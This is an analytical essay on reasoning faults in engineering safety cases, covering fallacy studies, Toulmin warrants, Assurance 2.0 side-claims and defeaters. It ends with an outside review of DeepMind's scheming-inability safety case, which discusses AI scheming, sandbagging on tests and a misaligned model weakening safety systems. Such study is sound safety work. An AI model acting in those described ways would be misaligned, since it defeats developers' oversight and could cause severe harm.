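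The claim in another of the safety cases was that the Opalinus Clay, a layer of clay in Switzerland, could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years. Both reviewers found this case the most convincing of the three. Reviewer B found no fallacies in its 22 pages. Reviewer A found three, but both reviewers later agreed that one, an apparent argument from ignorance, was acceptable reasoning. The other two were omissions of key evidence. Greenwell and colleagues also criticise the argument because it includes no evidence for its claim to treat uncertainties conservatively.

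The last was a preliminary study for managing all European airspace as a single system. The reviewers found 14 fallacies, including four red herrings, in its main diagrams, which filled only two pages. Both reviewers objected to the inference that the airspace is safe if each region is safe. An aircraft might be safe within each region but in danger when one controller hands it over to another.

The final lists for the three safety cases contain 45 fallacies in total. Judging from the figures, both reviewers had independently marked only 8 of them. Part of this gap arose because Reviewer A noticed the repeated inference in the aircraft-separation case, marked it a few times and then ignored it, while Reviewer B marked every instance. But each reviewer also marked two misleading uses of language in that case that the other did not. Reviewer A, who had more training in logic, found more kinds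 of fallacy there. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to make the list more complete, not to measure agreement, so the study gives only a rough idea of how reliably people can spot such faults.

The results also depend on what the reviewers knew and read. They were not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, and an expert might have seen a connection the documents didn't state. In the two airspace cases, they judged diagrams without the surrounding text, and both documents were preliminary. They assessed only the reasoning, so a fallacy on their list doesn't mean the airspace or the waste store was dangerous.

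### The fallacy that disappeared from the list

After the study, Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of fallacies for safety engineers to check arguments against. They started from five general collections, the longest of which had 107 entries. They removed emotional appeals and deliberate tricks because they assumed that safety arguments don't contain them. They also removed errors of formal logic, because a machine can check purely deductive arguments. After further cuts and mergers, 33 fallacies remained.

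The final list includes "irrelevant premise" but omits "drawing the wrong conclusion", although Reviewer A had found the latter three times in the aircraft-separation case. Greenwell and colleagues judged it unlikely to occur in safety arguments. They explain why they dropped several other fallacies, but they don't explain this omission. The list would therefore prompt an engineer to check whether each premise supports the conclusion, but not whether it was the right conclusion to argue for.

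A list for reviewers needs a separate entry for arguments like the one for the robot cell, where the premises support the conclusion perfectly but the conclusion does not address the hazard of the thrown part. The two fallacies could be treated as one mismatch, because when the premises support one claim and the author states another, we can blame either the premises or the conclusion. In a safety case the conclusion is usually fixed in advance, so it is natural to blame the premises. But this reasoning doesn't cover the robot cell, where the premises and the conclusion match.

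Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with and without their list. Such trials would be a better test of whether the list helps than the original study was.

### Automatic detection

Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, tried to hand part of the work to a computer. They translated the statements in a safety argument into formal logic, using a small vocabulary that they took from the study of European airspace, and described patterns that a program could search for. One pattern is

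safe(component 1) ∧ safe(component 2) → safe(system)

When the program finds this inference, it looks for another premise about how the components interact. If there is none, it reports a fallacy of composition, the same fault that both of Greenwell's reviewers found in the region-by-region argument. The program can also trace an argument back through its premises to find a claim that supports itself, and check whether a cited standard or authority belongs to the right field.

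This could help with the robot cell if somebody had argued that the cell is safe because the curtain and the gripper are each safe. Each component works as its designer intended, and the part flies out because of how the two interact. A warning that the argument omits interactions might lead the engineers to the hazard. But they could also silence the warning by adding the sentence "the components do not interact", since the program checks only whether the premise is there. The argument about hands would produce no warning, because its conclusion does not cover the whole cell.

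Yuan and colleagues leave red herrings, wrong reasons and wrong conclusions for future work. These fallacies made up two-thirds of the total in the aircraft-separation case. They are harder to detect because the program would need to know, for instance, that specifying a training course doesn't make it a good one. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't evaluated the method adequately, and suggest testing whether it can find the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues already identified.

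In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that translating safety arguments into logic improves them enough to justify the effort, and warns that fewer people could be able to read them. With fewer readers, there would be less chance that someone who knows about grippers notices what is missing.

Language models can process ordinary prose and draw on some information about grippers and training courses, so people could in principle use them to judge relevance where a pattern-matching program can't. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) present CoDefeater, a tool for finding defeaters in safety cases and similar arguments. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) investigate whether there is "any science behind the buzz" about using language models for this work.

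Testing such a tool requires safety arguments with known faults, and the Greenwell study shows why these are hard to get. A tool that agreed perfectly with Reviewer B would have missed most of what Reviewer A found in the whole-airspace case. Researchers could partly avoid this difficulty by planting faults themselves, much as engineers break a program to test its specification. They could take an argument that experts accept, replace the evidence about the gripper with equally impressive evidence about the curtain, and check whether the tool flags the mismatch.

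## Writing the link to the hazard into the safety case

A reviewer who reads "no hand reaches the moving arm, so the cell is safe" has to guess why the engineers think the second statement follows from the first. She may supply a reason they never had, or assume somebody else has checked the inference. Safety engineers have devised several ways to make authors write the reason down. Most draw partly on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s proposed a new way of setting out arguments.

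### Toulmin's warrant

Toulmin thought formal logic neglected much of people's everyday reasoning. Rushby (2015) gives one of Toulmin's examples in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*: scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. The premises support this conclusion but don't guarantee it. Toulmin divided such arguments into six parts, which the table illustrates for Peterson and for the robot cell.

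| Part | Peterson | The robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Peterson is not a Roman Catholic | The cell is safe to run |
| Grounds, the facts offered | Peterson is a Swede | No hand reaches the moving arm |
| Warrant, the rule that links the grounds to the claim | Scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics | A cell is safe if no hand reaches the moving arm |
| Backing, the reasons to accept the warrant | Church membership figures | Injury records from similar cells |
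| Qualifier, the strength of the claim | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Rebuttal, the exceptions | Peterson grew up in a Catholic family | The gripper throws its part |

The manager who signed the form for the robot cell relied on this warrant without stating it. If the engineers had written it down, a reviewer could have asked for its backing. Injury records would probably have counted against it, since OSHA lists injuries from projectiles as a separate robot hazard.

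The two main notations for safety cases, Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation, draw on Toulmin, but Rushby observes that their users seem to leave out the qualifier. A reader may therefore not know whether a step is meant to prove its claim or only to make it likely.

### Separate arguments for confidence

Goal Structuring Notation presents a safety argument as a diagram, with the top-level claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Hawkins and colleagues mark the links in the diagram and attach a separate confidence argument to each one. They distinguish three kinds of link:

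- an inference, where the author has to explain why the narrower claims are enough for the broader one;
- an item of context, such as a list of hazards, where the author has to explain why it is right for this system and free of errors;
- an item of evidence, where the author has to explain why it suits the claim and why people can trust it.

Each confidence argument gives reasons to believe the link, identifies what the authors still don't know, and explains why they can tolerate those gaps.

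Hawkins and colleagues want safety case authors to argue separately that their evidence is trustworthy and that it is appropriate. They think trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, so authors might otherwise neglect appropriateness. For example, the robot engineers could easily show that nobody tampered with the results of the curtain trials, but it would be much harder to show that these results were appropriate evidence about thrown parts.

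Their worked example is a safety argument for an imaginary insulin pump. It covers five hazards: too much insulin, too little, electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. Hawkins and colleagues think the step from "each hazard is under control" to "the pump is safe" is simple to justify, because arguing hazard by hazard is standard practice. But this step depends on the list of hazards, which needs its own confidence argument. If the robot engineers had used this method and listed only crushed hands, they would have had to explain why they thought the list was complete.

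A large safety case has too many links to write a confidence argument for each one, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest starting with the links that matter most for reducing risk. A writer who has never thought of thrown parts could easily decide that the hazard list is not one of them.

Rushby's objection to confidence arguments is more basic. He knows of no method for deciding how much one adds or when there are enough of them, and he suspects that some serve no purpose. He would prefer authors to strengthen the main argument until each step is deductive.

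### Side-claims

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) develops this preference into a method. It illustrates the method with an argument that a whole software testing process is sound. The argument has three subclaims: the means of judging the test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the same software that they will use.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might have gone wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side-claim, that these three conditions cover all the threats to the testing process. In general, a step then has the form

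(side-claim ∧ subclaim 1 ∧ … ∧ subclaim n) → claim

Logically, the side-claim is just one more premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby give it a separate place in the diagram because it explains why the subclaims, which are about the testing, are enough.

We can rebuild the manager's unwritten step about the robot cell in this notation, leaving out the probabilities to keep it short.

| Label | Role | Statement |
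|---|---|---|
| C | Claim | The cell will injure nobody badly enough to need hospital treatment |
| S | Subclaim | No hand reaches the moving arm |
| W | Side-claim | The cell can injure someone that badly only if a hand reaches the moving arm |
| D | Defeater of W | The gripper releases its part when the power goes off |
| E | Evidence for D | The gripper's manual, and a trial stop with a part in the jaws and nobody in the hall |

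Adding W makes the step from S to C valid, but W is false. The engineers' original argument was sound and stopped at S, so it contained no false statement for a reviewer to find. With W written down, a reviewer who knows nothing about light curtains can challenge it by thinking of another way someone could get hurt.

After accepting D, the engineers might fit springs and add a second subclaim, that no part leaves the gripper except onto a table. They would then have to change W to say that the cell can seriously injure someone only if a hand reaches the moving arm or a part escapes. The next reviewer might ask about electric shocks from the controller's cabinet, and the engineers would have to revise the step again.

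A side-claim can also be useless. For example, "if S, then C" would make the engineers' step valid, but it has the same fault as Botting's premise about roses and Einstein. W is better because it gives a reason that a reviewer can test against particular accidents.

If the people writing the safety case can't yet think of an adequate side-claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the placeholder "something missing here". The placeholder makes the step deductive in form but has no evidence to support it, which reminds everyone that the step is unfinished.

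### Defeaters and remaining doubts

A defeater is easiest to write as a clause beginning with "unless". Gohar and colleagues give an example from a drone's safety case. The claim is that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

Barrett and colleagues describe three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a report that a flying part has put a worker in hospital. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as a fault in the timer used to measure how quickly the arm stops. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference. D is an example, because someone can still get hurt even if no hand ever reaches the moving arm. Reviewers who look only for undermining defeaters may improve every measurement and still miss the thrown part.

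According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a claim stands if the engineers refute the defeater raised against it. If the defeater is right, or nobody has investigated it, the claim becomes unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The claim does not become false, because D shows only that the argument has failed, not that a part will injure someone. The engineers can then change the argument or the cell, or record the defeater as a residual doubt if they judge it insignificant.

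The software that Bloomfield and Rushby describe treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, so it would treat W the same whether nobody had looked at it or ten experts had approved it. Rushby had earlier proposed the opposite default, where a premise counts as true only after a reviewer has accepted its evidence. That seems safer for side-claims about hazards, although reviewers would have more to sign and might start signing without reading.

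In Assurance 2.0, the search for defeaters ends when the safety case's authors are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a case "indefeasible" and acknowledge that the standard is very demanding, although it allows minor doubts that the authors know about and have decided to accept. The robot engineers might still have felt that they met it, because none of them doubted that the cell was safe.

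Barrett and colleagues expect developers to argue for their own system much as a defence lawyer argues for a client. They therefore recommend giving other people the task of finding flaws. These challengers come first from within the team, then from elsewhere in the organisation and finally from outside it. Barrett and colleagues hope the two sides' biases will largely cancel out, but this seems optimistic when the developer knows far more about the system than the challengers do.

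### What was measured and what is useful to know

Assurance 2.0 also splits the use of evidence into two steps. The first uses the evidence to support a claim about what was measured, and the second uses that claim to support the one needed in the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American bombers in the Second World War. The air force wanted to know where to add armour and had counted bullet holes in aircraft returning from missions. There were 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage but 1.11 in the engines, which suggested armouring the fuselage.

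The returning aircraft had denser damage on the fuselage than on the engines. To conclude that armour on the fuselage would save more aircraft, one needs the side-claim that the returning aircraft were typical of all those hit. They were not, because the count left out the aircraft that had been shot down. If enemy fire hit all sections about equally, the engines had fewer holes because aircraft hit there often did not return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour where there were no holes.

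The same check can expose a badly worded measurement. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example from the nuclear industry, an author uses the claim that a system "passed N tests" to show that it is reliable. Nearly any system will eventually pass N tests if failures don't count, so passing is about as likely for a bad system as for a good one. Bloomfield and Rushby change the measured claim to N successive demands without a failure and no other failures observed, which a bad system is much less likely to achieve.

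For the robot's springs, the measured claim might be that the gripper held a 2 kg part through 1,000 stops. The useful claim is that it will hold every part for ten years. The side-claim is then that the tests represented ten years' use. A reviewer can challenge it by asking how old the springs were and whether any parts were oily.

### A side-claim in an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues apply the method to their illustrative case about AI-enabled cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that developers can detect a novel type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. The time limit matters because another claim is that such an attack would cause no more than $1 billion of harm in that time.

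The seven-day claim rests on three subclaims: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case, and staff take the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false. That leaves at most five days for the revision. But even if each activity meets its deadline, delays between them could push the total past seven days. For instance, the monitoring team might report an attack on Friday, and the people who revise the safety case might not start until Monday.

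Barrett and colleagues add the side-claim that the three activities happen in sequence, without delay between them, which makes the argument valid. The chance of a delay is the same as before, but a reviewer can now see which claim to question and can ask, for example, who receives the monitoring team's report at the weekend.

The developer has successfully tested its emergency procedure for taking the system offline, and another side-claim in the same case is that the test was representative of real conditions. Barrett and colleagues add the defeater that staff won't follow the procedure under pressure. A test can show that the procedure works when everyone follows it, but during a real attack executives would also have to accept the cost of shutting down a product.

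The $1 billion claim needs an even stronger side-claim. Its evidence is that no novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of harm within seven days of detection. To apply this to AI-enabled attacks, the developer has to justify treating them as similar to earlier ones. A reviewer might well reject the comparison, since people worry about AI-enabled attacks partly because they could be faster or more widespread.

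The argument also holds only if the harm stops when the system goes offline. An attacker who had already used the system to write working attack code could carry on without it.

Once a case has side-claims, its authors can try to calculate their confidence in the conclusion. If the claims are independent, they multiply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues assign illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the three subclaims, given their evidence. Even if every side-claim were certain, confidence in the seven-day claim would be only

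0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 43%

They also calculate that reaching 95% confidence in a fragment with seven components requires 99.3% confidence in each one. A full safety case would have many more components.

Multiplying probabilities also means that deleting part of an argument raises the calculated confidence, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. Suppose the robot engineers are 95% confident in their subclaim about hands and 90% confident in the one about thrown parts. Together these give 85.5%. If the engineers delete the second subclaim, the figure rises to 95%, although the cell is just as dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the shortened step would no longer be deductive, so it would need repair before any calculation. In the robot cell, the repair would require the side-claim that only contact with the moving arm can injure anyone. The calculation therefore gives a sensible answer only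 if somebody checks the side-claim first.

### The Overarching Properties

Aviation regulators have tried a different approach, which states in advance what the argument has to establish. The current guidelines for aircraft software, known as DO-178C, list 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Rushby notes that they don't explicitly explain why meeting these objectives is enough. In the 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration began working with NASA, other regulators and manufacturers on a shorter alternative. The result was the Overarching Properties, three properties that an applicant would have to show a system has:

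- **Intent:** the written definition of what the system should do is correct and complete with respect to what people want it to do.
- **Correctness:** the system does what that definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

A program verifier can help with correctness, but an applicant has to argue separately for intent, the property that links the proof to the hazard. If the robot controller's behavior is defined only by the rule "cut the power when somebody breaks the curtain", the controller is correct but lacks intent, because people also want the cell not to throw things. Similarly, the A320's software at Warsaw met its specification, but people also wanted the aircraft to stop on the runway.

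Innocuity covers the opposite mistake, in which a system does something nobody asked for. Rushby discusses a related problem in DO-178C, where engineers have to show that the detailed software requirements match the broader system requirements. The software requirements might include a default action for every situation the other rules leave out, and the system requirements might not mention such situations. Engineers could trace every explicit rule to a system requirement and still overlook the default.

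A reviewer of the robot cell could also raise the thrown part under innocuity, since the definition does not require the jaws to open when the power goes off. A strict reader might object that innocuity applies only to unnecessary parts of a system, and the cell needs its gripper. The reviewer doesn't have to answer this objection, because the hazard also counts against intent.

Intent depends on knowing what people want. If nobody has thought of thrown parts, the engineers may compare the written definition with an equally incomplete idea of the desired behaviour and find that the two match. The property at least makes someone responsible for the comparison.

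### Should safety arguments be formal?

Rushby has argued for years that the steps in a safety argument should be deductive, and that a computer should check them where possible. One of his reasons is that when the premises of an inductive step strongly suggest its conclusion, there must be a missing premise that would make the step deductive. If the authors know that premise, they should write it down, and if they don't, Rushby argues, they can't estimate how large the gap in the argument is.

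The second half of this argument is doubtful. People can often estimate how frequently a kind of inference fails without knowing why it will fail next time. For example, if hazard analyses by similar teams have missed a serious hazard in one project out of five, 20% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that this team's list is incomplete.

His argument about reviewing is stronger. If every step is deductive, reviewers can check one step at a time, because the claim above must be true if the subclaims and the side-claim are. When a step has an acknowledged gap, reviewers have to search the rest of the case for whatever is supposed to fill it.

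Rushby also considers the objection that deductive steps are unrealistic because general statements about the world have endless exceptions. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless something rigid encases it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on. He accepts that nobody can list every exception, but he thinks authors should still commit to a definite list and tell reviewers that "this is where we make our stand", because a definite statement invites a more serious challenge than a vague one.

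Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, shows what a computer can contribute. He translated a short safety argument about a control system with three hazards into the language of PVS, a program that checks proofs. The work went as follows:

1. Rushby noticed that a paragraph about the quality of the software had no clear connection to the rest of the argument, so he added a rule to connect it.
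2. PVS proved that the system was safe, given that the three hazards were the only ones.
3. He imagined reviewers who worried that two of the hazards might occur together. He added this combination as a fourth hazard, along with a rule that controlling the two separately also controls them together. PVS again proved that the system was safe.
4. The imagined reviewers doubted the new rule and switched on a defeater that disabled it. The proof failed.
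5. The developers added evidence from a similar system, and the proof succeeded. The reviewers doubted that the systems were similar enough, and it failed again.
6. Both sides finally agreed to assume that at least one of the two disputed lines of reasoning was good. The proof succeeded.

Translating the argument exposed the disconnected paragraph, and PVS showed how each doubt affected the conclusion. But people had to think of the fourth hazard and question the new rules. In steps 2 and 3, PVS correctly proved that the system was safe from premises that a careful reviewer would reject. Rushby writes that the claim to have listed every hazard must be justified outside the formal proof, and that authors must show that the proved conclusion has "an interpretation that is relevant to the claim of the case".

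Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising safety arguments or similar arguments, and found no substantial evidence in any of them that formalising helps. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence. He credits only Rushby with openly treating the benefit as a hypothesis that needed testing. A single researcher selected the papers. The survey also predates Assurance 2.0, so it doesn't show whether that newer method works.

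Graydon also doubts that formal checking addresses the mistakes people make. Rushby had cited the Greenwell study as a reason for mechanical support, but Graydon points out that none of the kinds of fallacy the study found was strictly formal. A proof checker will accept a rule that code will meet its deadlines if it has been reviewed and has passed its tests, because the checker does not interpret the word "deadline". Graydon shows the same problem with a program that "proves" that the Desert Bank is beside a river from the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are beside rivers.

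Graydon also criticises the demand for deductive steps. Safety case authors often argue that all hazards are under control because they looked for hazards adequately and have controlled every one they found. They could make this argument deductive by claiming that they have identified every hazard, rather than that they looked adequately. Graydon says that would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction", since they would still have to infer from their search that they had found every hazard.

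Bloomfield and Rushby could accept this, because a side-claim is meant to move the doubt. "We have identified every hazard" is a definite claim that one missed hazard would refute, whereas "we searched adequately" could remain true after an accident. Moving the doubt is useful if reviewers then examine the side-claim more closely, and experiments would need to test whether they do.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an argument can be deductive without using symbols. Assurance 2.0 states its claims in ordinary language, and people judge whether each step is sound. A developer can therefore adopt side-claims without asking managers to read formal logic. Writing the whole case in a formal language like PVS takes more work, so it needs better evidence in its favour.

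### Evidence that these devices help reviewers

There is little direct evidence for any of them. Rushby describes an experiment in which Adelman and colleagues asked people to use Toulmin's approach to judge the soundness of arguments in two invented magazine articles. The results were inconclusive, and the experimenters advised caution about the value of such tools. The experiment is only weak evidence against using Toulmin's parts in engineering, because reading a magazine article is quite unlike reviewing a safety case.

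Hawkins and colleagues report that separate confidence arguments made the main argument shorter and clearer, but they base this on "preliminary experience" and give no measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby report some success in training engineers and managers with the ideas behind Assurance 2.0. Four years later, they wrote that systematically recording defeaters was still new and needed further evaluation. Both groups were reporting on methods they had designed themselves.

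Barrett and colleagues were more independent because they applied somebody else's method. They found it hard to produce credible probabilities, but thought that trying to do so could improve a safety case. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners about gaining confidence in safety cases. At most two mentioned Assurance 2.0. Thirteen had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

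The most encouraging report cited is of an external review that found a missile defence system vulnerable to inadvertent launch. Someone involved in challenging the safety case attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is one person's explanation of one success, and it supports bringing in outsiders more than it supports any particular notation.

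Gohar and colleagues searched 20 years of papers and added safety arguments from their own drone research, but ended up with only six arguments, from ten papers, that included defeaters. They sorted the defeaters into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies, changes in the operating context and invalid evidence. Reviewers could use these categories as a checklist, but six arguments are too few to show which defeaters reviewers usually miss.

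Graydon proposes experiments that would measure, for example, how long reviewers take when a computer has already checked for formal fallacies, and how well people with different backgrounds understand a formalised argument. These would help settle his dispute with Rushby, but none directly tests whether reviewers notice a missing hazard. To test that, researchers could give one group the robot argument as the manager understood it, "no hand reaches the moving arm, so the cell is safe", and another group the same argument with the side-claim written out. They would give both groups the gripper's manual, then count how many people in each group asked what happens to the part when the power goes off.

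## Two reviews of AI safety cases

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. In April 2026 six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in which they apply Assurance 2.0 to the argument and list the defeaters they found.

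### Two capabilities and an "or"

DeepMind's first premise is that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developers' intentions, would need two capabilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is

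H → (S ∧ A)
¬S ∨ ¬A
therefore ¬H

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The argument is valid. If the model did cause severe harm, it would have both capabilities, and the second premise rules that out. DeepMind supported the first premise with published literature and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests of the model.

The "or" makes the conclusion easier to support. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that its model lacks stealth and, independently, 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness. The probability that it lacks at least one is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%. But the reviewers think a model with only one of these capabilities could still cause severe harm, so they recommend arguing that the model lacks both. The probability of that is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The two estimates are also probably not independent, because a model that deliberately underperformed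 on tests (sandbagging) could spoil both sets of results.

The first premise depends on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company or taking it over, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind presents this as an inability argument, meant to show that the model is incapable of the harm. But the comparison works only if people oversee the model well, so the argument depends on the company's oversight as well as the model's abilities.

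### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the project for three months, roughly four person-months across the team. They first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. Then they drew up a model of the deployed system, brainstormed routes to severe harm and worked out four of them in detail. Two reviewers each checked the logic of one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The team also weighed the test results and built three counter-cases, arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

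The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's tendency to look for confirmation. Their contact with DeepMind was limited to a clarification of the top-level claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end, so they could not tell whether DeepMind had unpublished hazard analyses. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-authored Assurance 2.0, so the project was not an independent test of that method.

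Many of the reviewers' final objections were doubts they already had on first reading. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked DeepMind for the missing information before spending more time on it.

### Severe harm, but how severe and where?

The top-level claim in DeepMind's diagram is that an AI model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The safety case does not define severe harm, but another DeepMind paper describes it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society.

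The reviewers could not assess the claim without a threshold, so they chose more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Even the two sources they drew on use different thresholds. The reviewers report that under New York's RAISE Act, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or severely injures more than 50 people, while a British security agency's scale defines severe loss of life as 101 to 1,000 deaths. An accident that killed 60 people would meet the first threshold but not the second.

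The setting is just as uncertain. DeepMind wrote that the safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has 185,000 employees and develops Android, an operating system that billions of people use. The "AI model" could be the language model alone or the language model with its tools, memory and permissions. A model that only answers researchers' questions is much less dangerous than one that can change code in Android, but the top-level claim could describe either.

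### What the tests support

DeepMind gave the model five kinds of task to test stealth and eleven to test situational awareness. The reviewers considered whether each result was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. They gave verdicts in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective and because the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Support for the claim about stealth | Support for the claim about situational awareness |
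|---|---|---|
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The tests measure the capability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model lacks that capability in real use | Weak | Weak |

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks depend on whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its work, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tasks because it is bad at using tools. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In another, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. The reviewers counted this result as weak evidence against the claim, although they thought the test measured persuasion more than stealth.

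The bottom row of the table is weak mainly because the tests examined the language model on its own, mostly in single sessions. The reviewers' sketch of a realistic deployment has eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people in charge, and the tests cover one of them. As an invented example, suppose a model without the capability would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model that could show it in the tests would fail only 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, a failure raises our confidence that the model cannot show the capability in the tests to about 90%. But if a model that would have the capability in real use, with help from memory and tools, would still fail the tests 60% of the time, the same failure raises our confidence that the model lacks the capability in real use to only about 61%.

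DeepMind could narrow this gap by testing the whole deployed system, as the reviewers recommend. Better tests would strengthen the argument's second premise without affecting the first.

### If every test result were right

Even if the tests were perfect and the model lacked both capabilities, the argument would still depend on whether severe harm requires them. The reviewers therefore looked for cases where people had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth.

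On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost to the British economy alone at up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In each case a single change got through the company's ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

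Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it does not meet their definition. CrowdStrike probably does, and one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because engineers who do not know that their update is faulty have nothing to conceal, whereas a scheming model would. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised positions. This case is closer to scheming, but they do not develop it.

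The routes to harm that they worked out for an AI model make the same point more directly.

| Route to severe harm | Does it need stealth? | Does it need situational awareness? |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model causes the harm itself | Less than DeepMind assumes | Less than DeepMind assumes |
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems that people later rely on to control its successors | Generally not | Probably |
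| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | No | No |
| An employee mistakenly gives a model too much access | No | No |

The second row shows why the "or" matters. If DeepMind proved only that the model lacked stealth, its second premise would be true, but this route would still be open.

The bottom two rows would remain open even if the model lacked both capabilities. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer uses a coding agent on systems close to those serving customers. The agent changes some settings, automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. Later, a normal variation in demand sets off a chain of failures at Google Cloud that affects payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The model needs only the ability to write and modify code, and it needs no aims of its own. The reviewers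 call this moderately plausible without additional safeguards. They based that judgment on a group discussion rather than a measured frequency, but it is enough to show that DeepMind's two premises omit a way the model could cause harm.

### What DeepMind set out to show

DeepMind's paper repeatedly limits its claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety to severe harm "via scheming". The abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, which is weaker than "could not". The safety case covers only the model and its immediate successors within four months. DeepMind also listed many of the defeaters itself, acknowledging for example that the tests might be too hard or too specific, that it had few human results for comparison, and that economic pressure might lead a company to oversee AI models less carefully than it oversees employees.

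If we read the conclusion as a claim about scheming, an accident with a coding agent doesn't refute it, just as a flying part doesn't refute the robot engineers' argument about hands. But the top-level claim in the diagram doesn't mention scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded it broadly on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming. On this reading, the premise about oversight has to cover every accident too, and CrowdStrike is good evidence that the premise is false.

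The fault therefore depends on which conclusion DeepMind is defending, as it did with the braking system at Warsaw. The argument for the broad conclusion has a premise that is probably false. The argument for the narrow one might be sound, but anyone deciding whether to deploy the model would still need another argument about accidents. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either state the restriction in the top-level claim or add arguments that cover the other routes.

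Narrowing the claim is easier, but it works only if the remaining hazards are addressed elsewhere. DeepMind's wider safety framework has separate categories for misuse, AI research and misalignment. The reviewers point out that harm from a combination of these, such as a person misusing a misaligned model, does not fit any single category.

They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh for an exploratory paper. They praised DeepMind for making its argument unusually explicit and attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. Many other developers' safety claims would be harder to criticise this way because nobody has written out the steps.

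### Listing the hazards before dividing the argument

In established safety engineering, as the reviewers describe it, a team defines the system, identifies what can go wrong, sets targets for how safe the system must be, and then collects evidence that it meets those targets. DeepMind's paper examines sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers call these three threats a useful starting point but find no argument that the list is complete.

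All three are forms of sabotage, so DeepMind had already left out harmful mistakes before it divided its argument into stealth and situational awareness. Such mistakes have no obvious place in the resulting diagram. If DeepMind had started with a list of hazards that included them, it would have needed either a branch of the argument to address them or a sentence excluding them.

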